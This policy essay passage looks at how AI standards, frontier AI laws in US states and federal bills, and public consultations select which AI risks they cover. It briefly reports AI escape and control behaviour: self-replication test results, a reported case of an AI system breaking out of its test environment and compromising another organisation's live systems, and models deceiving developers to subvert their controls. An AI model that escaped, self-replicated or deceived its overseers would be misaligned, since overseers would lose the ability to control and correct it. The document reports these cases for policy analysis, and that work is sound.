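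ISO/IEC 42001 takes some account of loan applicants, since it includes an assessment of an AI system's impact and lets a lender adopt fairness as an objective. Fines and lawsuits also turn some of the applicants' losses into costs for the lender. But the organisation has a large say in how much weight to give harm to others, which JRC considers fundamentally different from protecting individuals.

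European drafters have largely acted on that view. In 2024 their committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission requested a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act. The May 2026 draft on risk management is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

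The European draft still leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. The lender's supplier would have to count the wrongly rejected applicants, but it could propose how many were tolerable, and the authorities could challenge its proposal.

### NIST's frameworks

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had a broader mandate but no power to enforce the result. Congress asked it for a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST published drafts in March and August 2022 and the final AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the economy and the environment, so it includes both the European and the ISO/IEC ideas of risk.

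The changes between the drafts were mostly structural. In March, NIST had sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. By August, it had replaced the three groups with a single list that included safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST organised the framework around these qualities, so it had no list of dangers from which to remove loss of control.

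NIST listed categories of risk in 2024, when it applied the framework to generative AI. Both the April draft and the final July version had twelve, including weapons information, false answers, privacy, bias, intellectual property and environmental impacts. NIST reworded some categories between versions, such as adding hateful content to the one on dangerous and violent content. Neither version had a category for loss of control or concentration of power. NIST said it had kept to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

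Guidance on the most capable models followed the same month, but NIST limited it to misuse, although President Biden's 2023 executive order had defined these "dual-use foundation models" partly by their potential to evade human control. In response to public comments, NIST issued a second draft in January 2025 with more on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and with advice for companies other than the original developer. Loss of control remained outside its scope.

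In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework. The framework was an odd target for the first two, because the 2024 document on generative AI gave much more space to false information and environmental damage, with a category for each. The framework did have a heading on diversity in the teams that manage AI risk. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. The administration was therefore removing societal harms from the agenda while leaving room for part of the loss-of-control problem.

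NIST's drafts over the following months were about security and measurement, including a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025 and advice on automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. A company could use a good benchmarking method to test for bias as well as hacking ability, but NIST was no longer likely to suggest testing for bias.

### New names for the testing institutes

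The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with four testing priorities: capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the security of the models themselves, and loss of control. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its remit. They emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

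The institute's work on loss of control grew after the announcement, although the announcement alone gave reason to expect it to shrink. In April 2025 the institute published a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and getting past identity checks. In July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In December it reported that leading models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in a controlled environment, so they show ability rather than a tendency to escape.

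"Security" was broad enough to cover this work, since a model that copies itself onto other people's servers is clearly a security problem. A model's bias toward some job applicants is harder to describe that way. The growth doesn't prove that the new name helped, because models were improving quickly and the institute might have expanded this work as much or more if it had remained a safety institute.

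The American institute, based at NIST, changed more. When it launched in 2023, its tasks included developing standards for safety and testing and ways to authenticate AI-generated content. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

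Its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that autumn, reflected these instructions. The centre compared the performance and cost of DeepSeek's models with those of American models, tested how easily attackers could hijack them, and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. It did not test whether the models would resist correction by their own developers. The centre may still have been doing such work, since this was only one evaluation and some of its testing for companies is private, but its public emphasis had moved to misuse and foreign competition.

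The institutes' international network also changed its name in December 2025. It had started a year earlier as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name that drafters cut from the Paris statement. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that emphasizes measurement, which officials can agree on even if they disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

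### The need for something to measure

Measurement is also the best argument for a narrow mandate. A laboratory can check whether a credit-scoring system's error rate differs between two groups, and two competent laboratories should get similar answers. Laboratories would have no agreed test for a standard that required a company to avoid contributing to an excessive concentration of power, and the company could not show that it had complied or know what to change. JRC therefore wants requirements that an assessor can verify, and warns that large numbers of abstract ones would be counterproductive.

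AI is hard to standardize even within these limits. Galisai (2026) points out that systems can behave unpredictably, depend heavily on their data and change over time, and that methods for evaluating them are immature. Galisai proposes general standards for the process and the evidence a company must produce, with separate thresholds for each sector. Asking for fifteen deliverables instead of ten would probably not have helped a committee that missed two deadlines with ten.

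The Commission was similarly cautious in its request. It required standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it defined as accepted good practice, not necessarily including research "still in an experimental stage". Most evidence on loss of control comes from experiments, so this condition would make a standard on the subject hard to write even if the Commission asked for one.

But the Commission's own list went beyond what is easy to measure. It asked the committee to deal with all fundamental rights because the law required it to, even though existing AI standards had hardly touched them. The committee then had to work out how to do this, and the May draft has an annex on deciding when interference with a right is acceptable.

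The British tests for self-replication are another case of a mandate coming before the measurements. In 2023 nobody had a standard way to measure that ability. By 2025 the UK institute could report a trend, because the government had told it to look for loss of control. Standards bodies reasonably wait for mature tests, so somebody else needs a mandate to develop them. The institute's mandate stopped covering bias in 2025, although researchers elsewhere continue to work on it.

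The Commission will soon have a chance to reconsider its list. Its request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, and if the committee has not finished the remaining standards by then, the Commission will have to extend the request or write a new one.

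## How harm thresholds in frontier AI laws select risks

Legislators need to define risks in terms a court can recognise, and American lawmakers have mostly used casualties and dollar losses. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The same definition includes a list of qualifying events, which excludes more kinds of risk than the thresholds do.

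### Turning a worry into a definition

To write a law addressing AI-assisted massacres, drafters have to decide how many victims are enough, how much the AI must have contributed if the attacker also had other help, and which kinds of attack count. A risk that fails any one of these tests is excluded.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026. On the AI's contribution, it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use, will "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

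- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 virtually identical to those in New York's law and California's SB 53, which came first. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

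A catastrophic risk is something that might happen, and a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which are events that have already happened, to the state.

The table compares the three state laws with two earlier texts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to report to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047.

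| Text | Harm | Link to the model | A model that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | "Serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety; no number | The model performs well at dangerous tasks | One of three examples of a dangerous ability |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Mass casualties, or for some events at least $500 million in damage | The model causes or "materially enables" the harm | No separate entry, but reportable without injury if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm |
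| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident | The developer's work on the model, or its use, "materially contributes" | A listed event, but generally reportable only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury |

SB 1047 did not say how many deaths make "mass casualties".

### From capabilities to casualties

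Biden's order defined the models it covered by what they could do. Early versions of SB 1047 took a similar approach, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows. They were concerned with a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause listed harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it. These harms included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

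By August 2024 the legislators had based the bill's threshold on harm instead of capability. The final bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". For cyberattacks, it added mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure, so an attack that cut off a hospital's power could count even if it did little financial damage. It also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Developers would have had to report when a model did something no user had asked for, or when its controls failed badly, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been harmed.

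After the controversy over SB 1047, state legislators put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 followed that pattern and became narrower during the legislative process. Under SB 53, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047 would have required developers to have that ability.

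By September, according to another California State Assembly analysis, legislators had merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They had exempted lawful activity by the federal government, drops in share value, and information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. They had also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

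This last change probably mattered most for loss of control. A model that escapes without hurting anyone gives a regulator a valuable warning, and the amendment made it less likely that the regulator would hear about such an escape.

City & State New York (2025) attributes significant changes in California's SB 53 to pressure from AI developers. It also reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal almost identical to SB 53. Legislators ended up rewriting their bill based on her proposal, with a few changes to strengthen it. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026 and that its effects include smaller penalties and a narrower group of covered developers.

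Illinois SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors will check more carefully than California or New York requires, but for the same risks.

The list of risks hardly changed the two times the subject moved to a new legislature, although Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict a new list each time. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* offers a reason: at the urging of industry lobbyists, lawmakers wanted the states to create a "de facto" national standard. A company complying in three states saves money if all three define catastrophe the same way. The drafting decisions that California legislators made in the summer of 2025 therefore also govern what developers must report in New York and Illinois.

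### A weapon built with a model's help

The definition fits best when someone with no training in chemistry uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. Nerve agents are chemical weapons, the release is a single incident, and the model provides help that would otherwise have required an expert.

The count combines deaths and serious injuries, so an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 35 qualifies with a total of 55. With only 25 serious injuries, the total would be 45 and the attack would fall below the threshold. A developer must plan for the risk in either case, because it has to assess foreseeable harm before anyone knows the number of victims. The number matters afterwards, when the developer decides whether it has to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an attack killed or seriously injured 45 people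 but could easily have harmed 500, lawyers could argue over whether that risk materialised.

The exemption for public information may also decide the case. If the man could have found much the same instructions in a library book, the risk doesn't count. But the other source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its chatbot by pointing to a competitor's.

These laws miss some of the most familiar forms of misuse, even though misuse is supposed to be the easy risk for them to cover. If the man instead builds a conventional bomb that kills 200 people, the deaths are four times the threshold, but his bomb is not one of the listed weapons. If he is a hacker who directs the model step by step and shuts down a hospital network, the clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply, because it requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered the hacker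 if the hospitals counted as critical infrastructure, since it included models that give "precise instructions" for an attack.

### A model that evades control and hurts nobody

Rep. George Whitesides' press release *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes an AI system that broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation in 2026 and then compromised another organisation's live systems without human direction.

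On paper, the state laws cover loss of control well. A similar escape by a frontier model from its developer would raise a catastrophic risk under the state definition if a worse version could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. That definition lists both evading control and unsupervised cyberattacks. A developer that had watched its model escape this way would find it hard to argue that the worse version was unforeseeable. The laws also require the developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

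Reporting has a different threshold. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". One person's injury would be enough, so the definition excludes a loss of control that only compromises a server.

A developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the model deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that left its test environment through a security gap may not have deceived anyone, so this rule might not cover it.

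New York could still learn of the escape indirectly, because large developers normally send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. But the developer probably wouldn't have to report the escape under the incident clause, because of the words "causing death or bodily injury."

### A slow gathering of political power

Suppose a state governor spends six years replacing officials with AI agents that follow the governor's orders. The agents choose which companies to inspect, draft lawsuits against hostile newspapers and keep files on opponents. Each step is small and arguably legal. By the end, nobody in the administration can refuse an order, and the result of the next election is effectively decided in advance.

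None of this qualifies, because nobody has died, the state has lost no property, and there was no single incident. Even if the law counted from one injury or added up harm over decades, the governor's project would still fall outside it, because the law also requires a listed weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape, and the project involves none of these.

The clause on evading control treats a model as dangerous when it stops obeying its developer or user, but in this case the governor is the user and the danger is that the agents obey. If a president did the same thing, the exemption for lawful federal activity could also apply.

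A lawyer might have tried SB 1047's catch-all, but would have had to persuade a court that losing a free election is a harm to public safety comparable with mass casualties. Drafters can certainly write broader definitions if they want to. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 2025 Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal as covering "serious erosions of civil liberties and competition" alongside loss of control and scheming by AI systems. (Why concentration of power so rarely gets a place of its own in law is a larger subject.)

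### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which started from the state definition but broadened it in some ways and narrowed it in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require harm to come from a single incident, and that an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. The draft was narrower in that it left out deceptive models.

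Their next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), restored the single incident in July and added deception. It kept the more important change, so developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one was injured. That would have included the escape Whitesides described if a frontier model was responsible, although the bill does not define exactly when control is lost. The drafters also added cyber weapons to the listed weapons, so the bill would probably cover the hacker who directs a model by hand, but it would still not cover the governor's six-year project.

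The July text also let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were before Congress by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and they differ mainly in when and how it could act.

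The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model that could guide a poisoner, so officials would have a chance to stop the model before an attack. An approval rule does less about a model that escapes during internal testing, before release. The SAFE AI draft fits that case better because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which describes the compromised systems fairly well. But this liability would not cover agents that carry out a governor's wishes, because they are doing what their user intended.

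Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. According to The Next Web, officials could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. They might be able to prove this about a model that was already helping somebody make a nerve agent, but they would struggle to prove it about one that had escaped once and done little damage. The test would also miss an accumulation of power over six years, because the risk would not be imminent on any particular day until it was too late to act.

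Whitesides's own proposal, with the Republican Pat Harrigan, would monitor how capable AI systems are becoming at doing AI research by themselves, rather than the number of victims. This is closer to Biden's 2023 approach, and it makes sense for a risk whose first unmistakable harm might be human extinction.

### What a number is good for

A developer facing a fine is entitled to know what the law forbids, and vague terms make that difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for tying duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. It points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

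Precise definitions also limit what politicians can do with a law. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047* on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines Newsom ordering the attorney general to shut down the chatbot Grok as a threat to democracy. The attorney general replies that the bill covers weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damage, and that posts on social media are none of these. This is a serious argument against adding concentration of power to the bill's list of harms, because an official who threatened democracy could abuse the power to block models on that ground.

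The other main argument for a high threshold is proportionality. Safety frameworks and audits are expensive, and a high threshold limits these requirements to the companies whose models could do the most damage. The law firm Akerman calls SB 315 "deliberately narrow" and estimates that it covers perhaps a dozen companies.

This certainty is partly an illusion, however, because the laws specify how big a catastrophe must be but not how likely. A developer that sees a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths must decide for itself whether that risk is "material". The statute also leaves each large developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons.

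Counting victims also works badly for harms that arrive in small pieces. Suppose unsupervised AI agents trick 200,000 people out of $10,000 each:

200,000 × $10,000 = $2 billion

Theft by false pretense is on the list, and the total loss is twice the $1 billion threshold. But if a court treats each theft as a separate incident, the largest loss is only $10,000. SB 1047 covered a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks", so it would have combined the harm from related cyberattacks, at least. Legislators could fix the newer laws quite easily by letting related incidents count together.

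Covering other gradual harms would require larger changes to these laws. A model that gives slightly wrong medical advice might contribute to two deaths a week in different hospitals, or 104 a year. No single incident would come near the threshold of 50, and bad advice to doctors isn't a listed event anyway. Hiring software that turns away qualified applicants kills nobody and destroys no property. The drafters clearly never meant these laws to deal with such harms, and it would be strange to regulate biased hiring software through the same procedure as nerve agents. Leaving these harms out is a problem only if no other law covers them.

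### Leaving the rest to other statutes

The amended RAISE Act makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer cannot use compliance with the Act as a defence to a discrimination claim. SB 315 was one of eight bills in a package from Illinois lawmakers. Both arrangements are better than the Bletchley scope note's referral of bias to other forums, because ordinary equality and consumer law already binds companies. But preserving other duties does not help where none exist, which is roughly the case for the governor's agents.

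At the federal level, the definition of catastrophic risk could also take powers away from the states. The June draft would have overridden state laws broadly. Capitol Releases reports that by July the sponsors had limited this to the catastrophic risks the bill addressed, and left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement to the states. Under this kind of clause, a narrow definition of catastrophe preserves state power, because states can still regulate the risks it leaves out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, feared that loose drafting would still override state laws on patient and consumer safety. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

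New York has a way to correct its definition through a new office in its Department of Financial Services. From January 2028 the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and it can recommend changes to the Act. It may use any information it considers relevant, and the public can report incidents too. But most of its evidence will presumably come from developers, who do not have to report most escapes that injure nobody.

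## How question lists shape public consultations

Officials write both the questions in a public consultation and the summary of the replies, so a risk can be left out because they didn't ask about it or didn't report the answers. This can happen even though anyone can reply, which makes a consultation look far more open than a summit with 100 invited guests.

### Where a worry can get lost

Suppose a ministry consults the public on how to make the most of AI in hospitals. An engineer wants to warn that hospitals could come to rely on systems nobody can correct, and a nurse wants to warn that one company could end up running them all.

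The engineer and the nurse both start with the preamble, where the ministry explains the consultation's purpose. If it mentions only shorter waiting lists, the engineer may decide that the warning is off topic and give up, as the Springdale administrators did with their grievances. The first question, how the ministry can speed up the use of AI, assumes that it should. The nurse, who would rather slow down, has to reject the question or answer a different one.

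When a consultation gives respondents a list of risks to tick, the list can strongly affect their answers. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked some voters an open question about which issue had mattered most to them, and read others a list of five issues, although they could still name something else. With the list, 58% chose the economy and only 8% gave an answer outside the five. Without it, the figures were 35% and 43%.

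So adding an "other" box does little to make up for what a list leaves out. Lists probably influence answers less in consultations than in polls, because people who reply to a ministry tend to have something particular to say, and organisations often submit a text they have already written. Lists also inflate the count for the risks they include. If the ministry listed loss of control, more people would tick it than would have thought of it themselves.

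Ranking questions can hide a worry everybody shares. If 100 people each pick their top three risks out of six, and all would have ranked loss of control fourth, it gets no votes. The ministry then cannot tell it apart from a risk nobody cares about.

The consultation deadline is easier to meet for companies and large charities, which employ staff to write replies, than for a nurse who has to write one after a shift. Somebody then sorts the replies into themes, and an engineer's warning may end up under "safety", next to complaints about wrong diagnoses.

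Some ministries also announce which option they prefer, but this may narrow a consultation less than leaving a risk off the question list. In the UK's consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, ministers said they favoured letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Respondents overwhelmingly rejected this. Writers and musicians had a lot of money at stake and were well organised, and the list included an option they favoured, which was to require licences. The ministers' stated preference may even have helped opponents by giving them a proposal to attack, which people concerned about an unlisted risk do not have.

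### Canada's thirty days

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), from the industry ministry, ISED, reports more than 11,300 respondents, a record for the ministry. ISED asked 26 questions under eight headings: research and talent, adoption, commercialization, scaling up companies, safe systems and public trust, education, infrastructure, and security. Respondents gave about 64,600 answers, or just under six each, so most people skipped most of the questions.

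The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces many of ISED's questions along with the lawyers' replies. The first is "How does Canada retain and grow its AI research edge?" The Swiss consultation on the Geneva summit also began with national strengths. ISED then asked, "Where is the greatest potential for impactful AI adoption in Canada?" It also asked about barriers to adoption and how to measure success, but none of its three adoption questions was about where Canada should avoid using AI.

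Respondents worried about loss of control could most naturally have written under safe systems or security, but concentration of power was harder to place. ISED asked what Canada needed to grow "globally competitive AI companies while retaining ownership, IP and economic sovereignty". This comes close to the subject but makes it about companies' nationality. Under that framing, one company coming to run every Canadian hospital would be a loss of sovereignty only if the company were foreign. A Canadian company in the same position would count as one of the "champions" the government wanted.

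Respondents could still raise a subject under a question that did not ask about it. The Canadian Bar Association proposed AI safety as a field where Canada could lead and, in answer to a question about attracting talent, wrote that AI had created "an existential challenge for humanity". People could also ignore the questions and email a submission, as Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*.

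ISED does not mention loss of control in its account of the online replies. It reports concerns about bias, privacy, job losses and AI's environmental footprint under safe systems, and about misuse, misinformation and weaknesses in critical infrastructure under security. Respondents did call for "human-in-the-loop systems", which may be how ISED summarized some replies about losing control. Concentration of power appears only as "foreign dominance". ISED's shorter web version, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, lists only four key risks: bias, privacy, job loss and environmental impacts.

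ISED used language models from four companies to sort the replies, and staff checked the results. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the ministry wanted a success rate of at least 90% in assigning answers to categories, but it did not explain its prompts or how it measured success. An overall rate like this is not much use for judging what happened to rare concerns. Suppose 300 of the 64,600 answers were about loss of control. The software could have put every one of them in the wrong category and still scored

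1 − 300/64,600 ≈ 99.5%

A simpler explanation is that few people raised loss of control. None of the eight headings was about the environment either, yet ISED reports environmental concerns under all of them except security. If enough people hold a worry, it seems to be reported whatever the questions are. ISED links to a dataset from the consultation, and if that includes the full answers, a researcher could settle the matter by counting the ones about loss of control.

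### A boycott and a sceptical public

Many Canadian civil society groups refused to take part. In an open letter to ministers dated 6 November, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), they objected to the survey's "leading language" and its emphasis on business. They also complained that none of the 28 members of the government's AI task force, who wrote separate reports on the same eight themes, represented human rights or civil liberties groups. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm, and the signatories suspected he had already made up his mind.

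They asked the government to rewrite the survey and extend the deadline to 2 February 2026. The government published its summary of the replies on that date, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

The signatories' complaint about wording is fair for the questions on research, adoption and commercialization, but it is much less clear that the wording produced the answers the government wanted. The minister's own staff at ISED recorded and published critical responses. Under the heading on scaling up Canadian companies, about the most promotional of the eight, they reported that "skepticism runs deep" and that many respondents warned of an AI bubble. Elsewhere they reported demands for strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for companies that break the rules.

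The boycott probably made the replies a little less critical. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, refused to answer what it called "biased questions" but sent the government recommendations based on its own survey. Groups that sent nothing had no effect on the count. Refusing to answer denies a government the chance to claim support, but the government still claimed a record turnout.

If the letter's signatories had written the survey, they might also have left out the risk of AI systems escaping human control. They listed harms they wanted the government to face, including wage discrimination, deepfake pornography, chatbot-induced delusions and the water use of data centres. The list, which they described as incomplete, doesn't include loss of control. The signatories were also hostile to prominent AI "evangelists", whose ideas they linked to eugenics. Their survey would have given respondents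 a much better place to raise surveillance and employers' power over workers, but perhaps no better place to raise loss of control.

### A questionnaire for governments

Governments also consult each other through questionnaires. In 2023 Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and led its talks on generative AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In June it sent members a questionnaire and asked the OECD, a policy organisation for rich countries, to analyse the replies, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a report for the Japanese institute JIPDEC.

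By then the G7 had listed topics for discussion. On 30 April its digital ministers planned discussions on governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and the responsible use of generative AI. The leaders named the same five topics in their 20 May communiqué, quoted in a presentation by Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025). They wrote only that discussions "could include" these topics, so they did not rule out others.

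上河辺 reports that all the governments that replied in June named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named threats to intellectual property and privacy. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner later told a parliamentary committee that the top risks were, in order, disinformation, copyright, privacy, and bias.

On 7 September the ministers announced that the OECD's report had identified the G7's main concerns. The G7 (2023) statement lists them as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety, "amongst others". Three of the six had been on the leaders' list since May. The ministers openly described the report as a stocktaking based on the priorities in the leaders' communiqué.

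The replies are somewhat circular. The working group that gave the OECD its material consisted of officials who had prepared the April meeting, so many of the people answering had probably helped choose the original topics. But governments that put disinformation on their agenda in April would probably still care about it in June. The replies are consistent with governments either following the list or sincerely agreeing with it.

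The exercise added privacy, fairness, and "security and safety" to the leaders' topics. "Security and safety" could include loss of control, but could equally mean hacked chatbots and faulty medical advice. Ministers did not name concentration of power as a concern, even though all seven governments had competition authorities that could have told them about it.

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes the questionnaire as a snapshot of a fast-moving field, meant to help guide talks on common priorities. The questionnaire's influence is clearest in the joint projects that ministers planned in September. Their example was research into telling AI-generated disinformation from real content, which addressed the risk that every government had named.

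The questionnaire had less influence on the code of conduct for AI developers. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed the finished code on 30 October, less than eight weeks after the ministers had announced their concerns. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) repeats the code's list of risks that developers should look for, which includes models that copy themselves. This loss-of-control risk is much more specific than "security and safety". It may have come from the United States, where leading developers had promised the White House in July to look for the same ability.

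The G7 did not update its description of the problem to match the remedy. In December its ministers published a policy framework that included the OECD report, whose key concerns still began with transparency, disinformation and intellectual property, as Japan AISI shows. A reader who used Bacchi's method of working backwards from the remedy would therefore find more risks than one who read the official statement of concerns.

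The OECD treats the more extreme dangers of AI as a separate subject. Its page on generative AI, *Risks and Unknowns*, warns that future systems might seek power or pursue hidden goals, which could lead to "collective disempowerment". It then refers the reader to the OECD's work on "AI Futures". A government that asks the OECD about generative AI could therefore get quite a different list of risks than one that asks about the future of AI.

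Writing a questionnaire that covers these subjects is not hard. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on European AI governance in several rounds, listed "Concentration of power to AI companies" and "Misalignment and safety risks of advanced AI models" as options, alongside disinformation. It also asked the experts what was missing from the list.

### What American states asked their committees

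A governor or legislature that sets up a committee on AI also gives it questions to answer. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied such committees' reports. They ran up to 64 web searches for each of the 50 states and found 31 with a committee, of which 18 had published a report. The reports came from legislatures, governors' task forces and state agencies, date from 2020 to 2025, and run from 5 to 100 pages.

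The researchers recorded every risk a report explicitly mentioned and matched it to the MIT list of 24 kinds of AI risk. They then compared the reports with the 65 research documents MIT used to compile the list. The table gives some of their results.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI that works worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
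| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 16% | 41% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and three mentioned concentration of power. The reports also covered benefits more thoroughly than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in a sector, and up to two for the risks. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 out of 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For agriculture, they described benefits but no risks.

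The committees' instructions may explain part of this. Eleven reports listed economic growth as a reason for the committee's work, and ten listed better government services. Fifteen listed responsible governance, so the reports were not purely promotional. But Wisconsin's governor set up a task force to "understand, adapt, and capitalize on" the changes that generative AI would bring, and a task force with those instructions is unlikely to recommend against using it.

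Migineishvili and colleagues write that the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was "largely absent" from the reports. This is plausible, and New Jersey's committee argued outright against delay. However, they make the remark in their discussion of the findings and did not code the reports for this option, so there is no count of how many considered it.

The choice of witnesses may matter as much as the instructions. New Jersey's committee wrote that the state should prioritise underserved communities, but 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed its work came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Schattschneider would have expected a list of risks that suited the companies. The states' emphasis on bias and lack of transparency doesn't fit that expectation very well, since the remedies would cost companies money. However, the states rarely mentioned concentrated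 power as a risk, which does fit.

The comparison with research is also a little unfair to the states. MIT chose its documents because they set out to classify risks, while many committees were asking how a state agency should use a chatbot. A report on that subject has no obvious reason to discuss an AI system with goals of its own. One researcher did most of the matching, in consultation with others, and the statistical threshold for calling a difference notable was lenient. Even so, the gap on concentration of power did not reach it, because 18 reports are too few to show much. (The paper also quotes recommendations from Alaska, which has no committee according to its own map. It presumably means Arkansas.)

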